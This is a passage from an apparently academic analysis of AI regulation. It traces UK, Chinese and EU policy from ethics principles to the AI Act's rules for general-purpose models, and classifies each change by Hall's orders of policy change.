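The 2022 paper told existing regulators to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself, to concentrate on serious risks, and to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens. A white paper in March 2023 kept this approach. It acknowledged that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, might need more attention, but called specific rules for them premature.

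The government also gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, initially meant to secure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage adoption. Within months Sunak turned it towards safety, and around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute. Its job was to test advanced models so that their abilities would not take the government by surprise. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first government body of its kind.

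State testing of frontier models was a new instrument, so by Hall's definitions it looks like a second-order change. It was also layered on top of existing regulation, since the existing regulators kept their responsibilities. The institute depended on companies' cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model before release.

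Binding rules seemed to come closer in Britain in 2024. In February the Conservative government predicted that every country would eventually want mandatory measures for the most capable systems, but said the existing approach was enough for now. Labour won the July election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. It repeated the promise in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans, but Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* noted that the speech named no AI bill. By January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate".

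In February 2025 the UK government renamed its testing body the AI Security Institute. Experts disagree about what this meant. Ritchie and colleagues say the institute's fundamental objectives did not change. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, sees a sharp turn away from safety and towards American priorities. She points out that Britain declined to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit that month, and that the institute dropped terms such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material. In her view, the institute now works only on security, meaning protection against attackers and malicious use.

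Rachovitsa has good evidence about language and diplomatic alignment, but weaker evidence about what the institute did. She acknowledges that Britain had helped lead the two latest rounds of joint testing with other countries' institutes. Ritchie and colleagues rely on the government's account, and their employer, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had organised a conference with the institute a few months earlier. The institute may well have narrowed its research, which would be a change in the settings of an existing instrument. Neither Rachovitsa nor Ritchie and colleagues describe a change in its legal powers.

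In March 2026 the stated priority moved again. Ministers now cared more about national AI capabilities and economic growth than about preventing risks, Hersey (2026) reported in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern*. The AI minister said the testing body needed no more statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if something went wrong. The King's Speech of 13 May again contained no AI bill, according to Jones (2026) in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. It did include a bill to let companies test products, including AI, in controlled environments called "sandboxes", as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *The King's Speech 2026* (2026).

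| Date | Stated priority | Main instruments in place | Safety law specific to frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Innovation | Existing regulators and guidance | None |
| November 2023 | Innovation, with growing attention to frontier safety | The same, plus the AI Safety Institute | None |
| July 2024 | Growth, and binding rules for the most powerful models | The same | None, but promised |
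| February 2025 | Growth and security | The same, with the institute renamed | None |
| Mid-2026 | Sovereignty and growth | The same, with sandboxes proposed | None |

Over these four years, Britain made one clear second-order change and several changes in stated priorities, but no third-order change. The same is true if the window starts with the 2023 white paper. But someone could describe a turn towards safety by looking only at 2023, or a turn away from it by looking only at 2025 and early 2026. Even the emphasis on sovereignty was partly a return to the taskforce's original purpose.

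It is harder to establish how a government ranks its goals than whether it has passed a law. A government may fail to legislate because it is short of time or can't agree on a text. Still, the decisions on record mostly favoured growth. In January 2025 the Labour government replaced the chair of the competition regulator because it considered the regulator's plans for growth inadequate. Ritchie and colleagues think fear of losing American investment may have delayed the AI bill. No known comparable decision from the period put safety ahead of growth, although one could come to light.

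### Counter-evidence from late 2026

In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain already had strict law on frontier development because copyright law made it illegal to build a frontier language model in the country. He therefore saw no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A lawyer Breese quotes thought he was overstating the position. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains on their material without permission, but this is not a ban on training. Copyright law is also meant to protect owners from copying, not to protect the public from dangerous models.

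A stronger objection comes from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October. The government said the amendment would help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026) describes much wider powers in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of the amendment. She writes that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer could come within the law as a "critical supplier" if, for example, an energy company used its model.

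If Smith is right, the amendment would give Britain its first binding instrument that reaches frontier developers. It would probably still be a second-order change, because the bill's purpose is to protect important services from cyberattacks. The bill was still going through Parliament in late November, with a House of Lords stage due on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Commons committee concluded that month that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and lacked powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

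Ministers meanwhile continued to reject a general AI law. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Smith cites some evidence for this concern from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in Britain, compared with the United States. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so other rules or commercial decisions must explain its 7%, and they may explain much of the EU figure too.

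### China's rules, service by service

China's record only partly fits the usual story of AI governance, in which ethics principles come first, followed by risk-based regulation and then frontier safety frameworks. It fits the first stage fairly well, but the sequence after that was different. In 2019, a government-appointed expert committee published principles for AI, including fairness, privacy and safety.

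| In force from | What the rules cover | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Providers that can influence public opinion register their algorithms, and users can turn off personalised recommendations |
| January 2023 | "Deep synthesis", such as face-swapping and voice cloning | Providers label synthetic content that could mislead people and verify users' identities |
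| August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Providers answer for content and training data, and those that can influence public opinion undergo a security assessment |
| September 2025 | AI-generated content | Services add visible labels and hidden markers |

China's first binding rules on algorithms took effect more than two years before the EU's AI Act entered into force, and they followed a different approach. Chinese regulators wrote separate rules for each kind of service, while the EU sorted uses of AI by level of risk. The strictest Chinese duties depended largely on whether a service could influence public opinion. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but the rules for particular services came first.

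Government checks also came early. In August 2023, Baidu and several other companies opened their chatbots to the Chinese public after receiving government approval. At the time, Britain had a taskforce that could ask companies for access to their models.

By Hall's definitions, each set of Chinese rules looks like a second-order change. Registration, labels and security assessments were new instruments for AI, but they served the government's long-standing internet goals of controlling public information and growing domestic industry. The balance between those goals shifted slightly. The April 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. Under the final version, they had to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and research they did not offer to the public was exempt. These changes look more like an adjustment of settings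 than a new ranking of goals.

Parts of the third stage have appeared in China too. Ritchie and colleagues list the Chinese developer Zhipu AI among the companies that promised at Seoul to write frontier safety frameworks. In 2024 a national standards committee published a safety framework that discusses the possible loss of human control over AI, but the framework is not binding. Stronger evidence of a paradigm shift would be a binding rule that applied to models because of their dangerous capabilities, including models never offered to the public, and that officials enforced even though it hurt Chinese industry.

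## How ethics principles lost authority to binding rules

The European Union appointed an ethics panel in 2018 and proposed a binding AI law in April 2021. Evidence slowly built up that ethics principles had little effect on what companies did, but no crisis comparable to Britain's oil shock or the run on the pound forced the change. The evidence made it hard to defend principles as a substitute for law, although it doesn't by itself explain why officials decided to legislate.

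### The spread of principles, 2016 to 2020

Hadfield and Clark recount that interest in AI ethics grew partly because people discovered that systems trained on carelessly chosen data would reproduce racial and gender bias. Governments took up the subject from 2016. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2022) cites OECD figures that by early 2020 at least 50 countries, counting the EU as one, had or were preparing a national AI strategy.

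Several groups tried to count the ethics documents, and their totals differ widely because they counted different things. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Gutierrez and Marchant describe the largest collection, 634 soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019. About 90% of them dated from 2017 to 2019. Marchant's *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* counts private standards, codes of conduct and certification schemes as soft law, as well as principles.

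AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) is narrower because it covers guidelines for automated decision-making and leaves out laws. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based research and advocacy group, gives the total as 167 on the inventory's front page and 173 in its description. The 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues compared are the narrowest set.

| Inventory | What it counted | Total | What it found about enforcement |
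|---|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez and Marchant | Programmes of any kind that governments could not directly enforce | 634 | About 30% publicly mentioned a way to enforce or implement them |
| AlgorithmWatch | Guidelines for automated decision-making, excluding laws | 167 | Ten had practical enforcement mechanisms |
| Jobin and colleagues | Documents with ethical principles or guidelines | 84 | Unclear who should oversee compliance |

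Gutierrez and Marchant's inventory put enforcement at 30% and AlgorithmWatch's at about 6%, probably mostly because they defined it differently. Gutierrez and Marchant counted any public mention of a mechanism, such as a committee or a set of internal indicators. AlgorithmWatch asked whether the issuer could penalise anyone who broke the rules. Even AlgorithmWatch's test was fairly generous, because a company could pass it with an ethics board that could only question decisions.

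Both companies and governments used ethics principles. Public bodies created 36% of the programmes in the Brookings account, the largest share of any group, so governments were partly responsible when the principles failed to deliver.

### How principles were supposed to work

Many AI principles were modeled on medical ethics, or at least resemble it. The four classic principles of medical ethics are respect for patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group proposed a similar list for AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Developers were supposed to turn broad commitments like these into design requirements, much as doctors turn theirs into clinical practice.

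Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that the comparison between AI ethics and medical ethics fails because medicine has institutions that put its principles into practice. Hospital policies, review committees and precedents have already translated the four principles into more specific guidance, so doctors rarely settle a case by consulting the principles themselves. Licensing boards can punish doctors who ignore that guidance. Doctors also owe legal duties to their patients, whose interests come first. A private AI company's main duty is to its shareholders, and it has no equivalent of the patient.

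Putting a principle into practice takes at least two steps, first turning it into a norm for a particular field and then turning that norm into a technical requirement. Mittelstadt points out that agreement on the principle doesn't settle either step, because each one involves a new choice between values.

Suppose a bank promises that its lending software will be fair. In one neighbourhood, 60 out of 100 applicants would repay a loan, and in another, 40 out of 100 would. If the software identified these people perfectly and approved only them, it would approve 60% of applicants in the first neighbourhood and 40% in the second. The bank could instead approve applicants at equal rates, 50 from each neighbourhood, but it would then refuse ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not. The bank could call either policy fair, and a programmer couldn't tell from the word "fairness"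 in its published principles which one to build.

Principles can also conflict with one another. Jobin and colleagues give the example of reducing bias, which often requires larger and more varied datasets, and protecting privacy, which gives people more control over their data and so lets them decline to provide it. Most of the guidelines did not rank the principles, so developers decided which to prioritize.

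The issuers also proposed different remedies. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations made most of the proposals for outside audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Companies also wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness and bias. This may be only a difference in vocabulary, but in many countries people can sue over discrimination.

There is a little direct evidence on whether ethics codes change behaviour. EngageMedia's *Problems in putting principles into practice* describes a 2018 study that surveyed 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. It tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, influenced their answers on matters such as data collection and honesty to customers. The effect was "almost zero". The study covered only one general code for software,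 and a survey can't show what people do under pressure at work. But Hagendorff, who analysed 22 of the main AI guidelines in 2020, also asked whether they had any real impact on decisions and answered, "No, most often not."

AI principles had only a few years to prove themselves, whereas medical ethics developed over a much longer period. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847, and the United States passed its National Research Act only in 1974, after the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. But this history doesn't support relying on principles alone. In Mittelstadt's account, medicine's rules became more specific after terrible failures, and institutions with real powers supported them.

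### Ethics washing

The critics' more serious charge was that companies did not intend the principles to work. This is called "ethics washing," which means using the language of ethics to fend off criticism and regulation. A company that does this argues, openly or not, that its self-regulation makes a law unnecessary. Mittelstadt thought the charge was hard to dismiss because, whatever the companies' motives, their commitments gave policymakers a reason not to regulate.

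The best-known episodes involved Google. It published AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. In late March 2019 it announced an outside advisory council on the ethics of its technology. Thousands of employees objected to one of the eight members, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it.

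In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from training data. Managers wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

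Neither episode proves that Google adopted its principles in bad faith. The council collapsed over its membership, before it had considered any products. But Google could create an ethics body and abolish it within days, which shows that the company kept the final say. The dispute with Gebru was more damaging in this respect because it concerned research on the company's own line of business. Advisory councils and ethics teams look like what Hall calls stretching, because companies added them to make up for the lack of enforcement without giving up control.

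The dates also limit how much these events can explain. Gebru left Google about a year after the new European Commission took office with a promise to legislate, so her departure may have hardened opinion but can't have started the process. Google's council did end before that promise was made, but there is no evidence that one influenced the other.

If ethics washing was meant to prevent regulation, it failed in Europe, at least beyond the short term. It may have worked better in the United States, where Congress had not passed a general AI law by then, but this is hard to tell because Congress might not have passed one anyway.

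### What principles contributed to later law

Defenders of soft law argue that voluntary rules can have force when someone outside the company controls something it wants. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI* gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals publish only scientists who can show that they follow the agreed standards. This gives scientists a strong incentive to comply. AI developers had no equivalent, because a company does not need a journal's approval to sell a product. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) notes that even the guidelines of the IEEE, the world's largest association of engineers, had little effect at Facebook, Google and Twitter, although many of those companies' engineers were members.

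The other argument is that principles changed what people discussed, and that lawmakers later drew on those discussions. AlgorithmWatch criticizes weak guidelines, but its researchers still think the guidelines influenced which problems developers worked on. They observe that by 2020 companies and institutions were discussing algorithmic bias almost by default when they introduced AI systems. AlgorithmWatch also points out elsewhere that employees, campaigners and academics can hold a company to a promise it has published.

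The clearest evidence of this shift is in EU documents. In 2019, the Commission's expert group published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In the explanatory memorandum to its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission wrote that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from those guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest counterpart in the 2021 proposal |
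|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| Technical robustness and safety | Duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Duties on the quality of training and test data |
| Transparency | Technical documentation and instructions for users |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | A duty to examine data for possible biases |
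| Societal and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Record-keeping, quality management and fines |

The vocabulary of the principles carried over unevenly into binding rules. Fairness became mainly a question about data, which is easier to check than whether a decision was just. Environmental well-being did not become a duty. It had been a minor theme in the principles too, since only 14 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues studied mentioned sustainability.

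Mittelstadt wrote in 2019 that a principles-based approach could count as a success if it led to a single regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The AI Act meets that standard only in part. Providers' duties under the Act are mostly to make and document a safe product, and they fall well short of what a doctor owes a patient.

### From the expert group to the Commission

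The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The members came from universities, civil society and companies such as Google, Zalando and Bosch. *Artificial intelligence on the European Commission's agenda* (Cvetkovska, 2021), a bachelor's thesis that traces the process through 20 sources, reports that the Commission set strict deadlines and pressed the group to work fast. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018 and the final version in April 2019.

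One member of the expert group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, publicly criticised the result. He had wanted "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe would never allow, but business representatives had reportedly pushed for softer language. He concluded that a panel which had to compromise with industry could not draw such lines, and that realistically only the incoming Commission could. This is the account of one participant who had lost the argument, but it shows that at least one member had by then stopped looking to the group for a decision.

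In June 2019, however, the group recommended a risk-based approach to regulation and a ban on the mass scoring of citizens, both of which later appeared in the Commission's proposal.

In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for European Commission president, promised to "put forward legislation" on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. She could promise only a proposal, because EU laws have to be adopted by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. Her pledge still used the language of ethics, but it committed her to proposing binding law rather than ethics principles.

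Von der Leyen took office in December 2019 and missed the deadline. In February 2020 the Commission instead published a White Paper, a document that sets out plans for consultation. It suggested binding requirements for AI applications that were both in a sector where serious risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and used in a way that made such risks likely. Other applications could earn a voluntary quality label. About 160 civil society organisations submitted comments, according to Cvetkovska. The legislative proposal followed on 21 April 2021, almost 17 months after von der Leyen took office.

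The Commission considered relying mainly on a voluntary labelling scheme, writing separate rules for particular sectors, or imposing mandatory requirements on all AI systems. It chose binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest, so principles kept a place in the proposal only where the Commission thought the risks were low.

This shift in authority differs from Hall's British case, in which politicians overrode Treasury officials and most economists. The Commission had created the expert group, set its timetable and could reject its advice, so it had no rival to override. Authority moved mainly away from companies. In 2018 a company's board or ethics team decided what "fairness" required of its products. From 2019 the Commission was preparing to decide at least part of that question, about two years before it proposed a legal text.

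### The risk tiers of April 2021

The proposal covered uses of AI. Büthe and his colleagues (2022) suggest that this may be better than regulating the technology itself, which is complex and changes in ways that are hard to predict. But this approach left no obvious place for a general-purpose model whose uses nobody had chosen yet.

| Tier | Example | What the proposal required |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A public authority scores citizens on their social behaviour, and they suffer unjustified treatment as a result | A ban |
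| High risk | Software ranks job applicants | Checks before sale, human oversight, documentation and monitoring afterwards |
| Limited risk | Someone publishes a realistic fake video | Disclosure that the video is artificial |
| Minimal risk | A video game uses AI to control its characters | No new duties, with voluntary codes of conduct |

Most of the work for companies would be in the high-risk tier. According to Fry, a provider first puts the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the legal requirements. The provider then registers the system in an EU database, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the system on the market. If the system changes substantially, it must be assessed again. The 2021 proposal set the highest fines at €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, slightly below those in the final Act.

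The EU already had experience with this kind of regulation. Under its meat safety rules, for example, farmers and abattoirs share information about possible contamination, and animals that appear risky are examined further. Heath had no worked-out alternative in 1972, but the Commission could borrow one from product safety law.

Risk tiers still required the value judgements that had made the principles fail. Fry cites Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who identify five tasks for any risk-based regulator. It has to define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and match its institutions and resources to those categories. Companies did most of this themselves under ethics principles. The proposal would have EU lawmakers define the protected interests, the limits and the categories, while most providers would still assess their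 own systems.

Fry also doubts that risk is always the right concept. For some AI technologies, nobody can calculate the probability or size of the harm, so a regulator who assigns them to a risk tier may be presenting a guess as a measurement. Hadfield and Clark object that governments have left much of the technical detail to standard-setting organisations in which industry has a large role. If a private standards committee decides how much bias in a dataset is acceptable, companies regain some of the authority they lost in the statute.

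### Why the Commission acted

Studies of the EU's AI regulation reform give more weight to other causes than to the failure of principles, though that failure is a plausible cause. Justo-Hanani (2022), in *The Politics of Artificial Intelligence Regulation and Governance Reform in the European Union*, traced the policy from 2017 and tested three explanations: competition with other economies, the structure of the EU's institutions, and what domestic actors within the EU wanted. Justo-Hanani concluded that all three drove the reform and together explained how the EU defined the problem, put it on the agenda and reached a decision. The study describes the result as an incremental approach to regulation.

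The study finds that all three explanations are right, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The failure of ethics guidelines is not one of the three, though it could have influenced the preferences of domestic actors, for example by persuading civil society groups to demand a law. This is an inference that the study was not designed to test.

Cvetkovska applied Kingdon's theory of policy windows to the same events. She found that the Commission justified action by citing gaps in the protection of existing rights and research on risks such as discrimination. The documents she studied did not specifically refer to events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data, or deaths involving driverless cars, though journalists had written about both. This is only modest evidence that no focusing event was needed, because a scandal may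 have influenced officials even if they didn't cite it. In her account, the window opened when a new Commission took office, which happens every five years with or without a crisis.

Regine Paul, a political scientist who analysed policy documents and interviewed experts involved with the Commission and the expert group, emphasises economic competition. According to the University of Bergen's *New article by Regine Paul explains drivers of EU’s landmark AI Act*, she sees the risk categories as part of an attempt to build a European AI market that could compete with the United States and China. On this reading, the Commission wanted to protect citizens and create a common market, and voluntary principles could not create that market because they would not stop the 27 member states from passing different laws.

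These accounts suggest that the new Commission, with its concern for the single market, was the main force behind legislation, while the weakness of principles removed an alternative to it. That weakness was hardly an anomaly in Hall's sense, because supporters of the approach could explain why it might fail. Marchant favours soft law but described the lack of direct enforcement as its core weakness.

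### Second-order or third-order change?

The strongest argument for calling this a second-order change is that the values stayed much the same while the instruments changed. Six of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines have a binding counterpart in the 2021 proposal. Economic goals also persisted. Germany's 2018 AI strategy, for example, promised to make German industry more competitive and to achieve progress "in the interest of its citizens". Fry's list of the AI Act's objectives includes safety, fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors and a single market for AI.

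The best argument for a third-order change concerns what happens when those goals conflict. Under voluntary principles, a company could decide that a profitable product was worth some loss of privacy or fairness, and nobody could overrule it. The proposal would have banned some products however profitable they were, and kept high-risk ones off the market until they met its requirements. Someone who thinks commercial freedom had been the real priority, despite the written principles, could reasonably call this a new ranking of goals.

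That argument is strongest for the bans, but they covered a short list of practices, and some had exceptions. Police could still use live facial recognition in public to search for a missing child. The Commission expected the vast majority of AI systems to fall into the minimal-risk tier, where companies would remain as free as before. Ethics principles were also probably never a coherent paradigm, since the guidelines mostly left open which principle should take priority.

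Second-order change therefore seems the better classification, though none of the studies classifies the change in Hall's terms. This classification also applies only to what the Commission proposed. In April 2021 companies had no new legal duties, and the first bans did not apply until February 2025. The evidence for a third-order change would be stronger if European authorities repeatedly enforced the rules against valuable products and governments accepted the economic cost.

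## How general-purpose models strained the EU's risk categories

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by how people use it, which works well enough for a product with one use. The developer of a general-purpose AI model may not know which of its many possible uses customers will choose. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that such a model is hard to fit into any risk category because, by definition, it isn't limited to a specific purpose.

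For example, three firms might build products on the same language model:

| Product | Category under the 2021 proposal | What its maker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Minimal risk | Nothing new |
| Hiring tool that ranks applicants | High risk | Check data for bias, document the system, allow human oversight and certify it before sale |
| Tutor that chats with pupils | Limited risk, or high risk if a school uses it to assess them | Tell pupils it is a machine, or meet the same duties as the hiring tool |

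The proposal's risk categories fit each product built on a general-purpose model, but not the model itself. If officials had classified each model by its riskiest use, nearly all general-purpose models would have been high-risk, even those used mostly to filter spam, because customers could use almost any of them for hiring. Officials could also have classified a model by the purpose its developer intended, but the developer had no particular purpose in mind.

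It was also unclear who could do the required checks. The maker of the hiring tool would have to examine the training data for bias, but the model's developer had chosen that data, and the toolmaker might never have seen it. The developer might have no duties at all. If the model tended to rate women's work below men's, the flaw could appear in both the hiring tool and the tutor. Other dangers, such as helping a criminal write malicious software, were unrelated to the purpose of any of the three products.

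Officials also could not easily estimate the probability or severity of harm from a model without knowing how people would use it. This looks like an anomaly in Hall's sense, because the EU's approach could explain harm from each product but not from the model the products shared.

### From exclusion to inclusion, 2021 to 2022

Critics noticed the gap within months. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, responded to the Commission's consultation on 4 August 2021 with the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). According to a literature note on the paper, one of its examples was GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model that often linked Muslims with violence in its output. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the institute and others warned that the proposal had no way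 to handle models that cut across its high-risk categories. Uuk is the institute's head of European policy and helped shape the provisions that followed.

On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, circulated a text in which it argued that general-purpose systems had no "intended purpose", so selling or using one should not by itself trigger any duties. The law would cover these systems only in combination with a high-risk application, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). Uuk describes the text as an early hint that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment, which is a generous reading because the treatment it proposed was an exemption.

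The Slovenian text arguably applied the use-based approach most faithfully. A system without a specific purpose had no risk category, and therefore no duties attached to it. This kept the law coherent, but the maker of a hiring tool built on such a system would still have been responsible for a model it couldn't inspect.

France took over the presidency in January 2022, and on 13 May it proposed deleting the exemption. New articles would cover general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems". Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explains that providers of these systems would take on some of the duties and cooperate with the firms that built the final products. That month the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cited a warning from ALLAI, a responsible-AI organisation, that an exemption might stifle innovation,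 presumably because the duties would fall on smaller firms that build on other companies' models.

The common position that the Council of the EU adopted on 6 December 2022 did not apply the high-risk rules directly to general-purpose systems. The Commission would later specify how the rules should apply, after a detailed impact assessment, according to *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, objected that broad regulation of such systems "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". Any duty on a system with no known use does depart from classifying systems by their use, but the Council departed from it only slightly, because its duties still depended on whether a high-risk use was possible.

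OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, on 30 November. The French text was six months old by then, so ChatGPT's release can't be why the Council decided to cover general-purpose AI.

### ChatGPT and the Parliament's position

By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The European Parliament was still working on its version of the law, and *The EU AI Act*, an article from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, calls this timing fortunate.

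In June 2023 the Parliament adopted a position with separate rules for "foundation models". Before putting one on the market, a developer would have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. It would also have to register the model in an EU database and describe the risks it had not dealt with. Developers of models that generate content would also have to guard against unlawful output and publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

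The Parliament's version would have regulated the model before anyone built it into a product. In the example above, the developer would have had duties even if its only customer made spam filters. Under the Council's version, the developer's duties would have depended on the model having a possible high-risk use. *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the EU, 2023), a note from the Council presidency, later described the two versions as focusing on different parts of the chain from model to product but reflecting similar concerns.

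Campaigners and companies disagreed about how strict the law should be. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*, a brief with more than 50 signatories, argued against any exemption for general-purpose models. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault, warned in an open letter that the law could drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. The Berkman Klein article cautioned that adding goals as broad as democracy would produce a catch-all law with little effect.

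Uuk thinks ChatGPT made an already known problem "politically impossible to ignore". The problem and one remedy came before ChatGPT, and direct duties on models came after it. This order supports a fairly narrow version of Uuk's claim and fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. But the Parliament also wanted more protection for fundamental rights throughout the law, as Gstrein and colleagues note, so it might have gone further than the Council even without ChatGPT.

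### Risk discourse after ChatGPT

In *Post-GPT Policy*, Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025) looked for shifts in how EU policy-related documents and news articles discussed risk, using the spread of general-purpose AI after ChatGPT and the introduction of the AI Act as reference points. According to Aalto University's *Corpora of AI discourse 2020-2024*, their corpus contained 806 documents from 2021 to 2023, including 432 news articles.

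The researchers used a guided version of BERTopic, a program that converts passages into numbers representing their meaning, groups similar passages together and lists the words typical of each group. They guided it by giving it some words to start from. They then read the content closely themselves, since no one can tell from a list of words like "security" and "system" what the writers were worried about.

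They found an emphasis on cybersecurity, the unequal distribution of computing resources between regions, education and AI literacy, and the effects of risks at scale. The last theme comes closest to the anomaly, because a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. Unequal computing resources and AI literacy have more to do with Europe's capacity to build and use AI, and a government could address them without regulating models. ChatGPT's effect is also hard to separate from the AI Act's, because the EU was negotiating the Act throughout the period.

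Other studies suggest that the press changed its tone more than the Parliament did. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), which was not specific to the EU, found that coverage became more cautious and even alarmist. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the Parliament's narratives about AI stayed largely unchanged from 2020 to 2024. According to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from CAIS, the German research centre where Goldmann works, the Parliament's documents kept expressing confidence that AI could be governed and calling for coordinated regulation.

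*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) found a clear change from "aspirational ethical AI" to "operationalised legal AI". It compared four documents by the Commission's expert group from 2019 and 2020 with the Act and three texts that explain or implement it. Statutes usually cover enforcement in more detail than guidelines do, so the change probably comes more from the type of document than from ChatGPT. Risk was a prominent theme both before and after the Act.

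The Parliament therefore wrote quite different rules while describing AI in much the same way. This is some evidence against a paradigm shift, although politicians could have kept the same description while changing what they would give up when their goals conflicted.

### The December 2023 deal

In autumn 2023 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission met to agree on a single text, in negotiations known as a trilogue. France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged the Parliament's approach. Gstrein and colleagues describe a clash between a Parliament focused on fundamental rights and member states that were friendlier to industry. France's Council presidency had brought general-purpose systems into the law in 2022, but a presidency is supposed to broker compromises, so that text may not have reflected what the French government itself wanted.

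There were also rumours that negotiators exempted open-source models from some duties to help European companies such as Mistral AI, a French start-up.

The details changed quickly between drafts. On 28 November the Council presidency proposed a compromise with what it called "only very limited obligations". All developers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate them, and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would face extra duties. The draft also set a threshold of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, lowered the computing threshold to 10²⁵ and dropped the automatic user threshold. It required evaluations only for the most capable models, and added adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The negotiators reached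 a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

The final Act puts these rules in a separate chapter. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give the firms that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for respecting copyright under EU law; and
- tell the public, in summary, what material it trained the model on.

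Developers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

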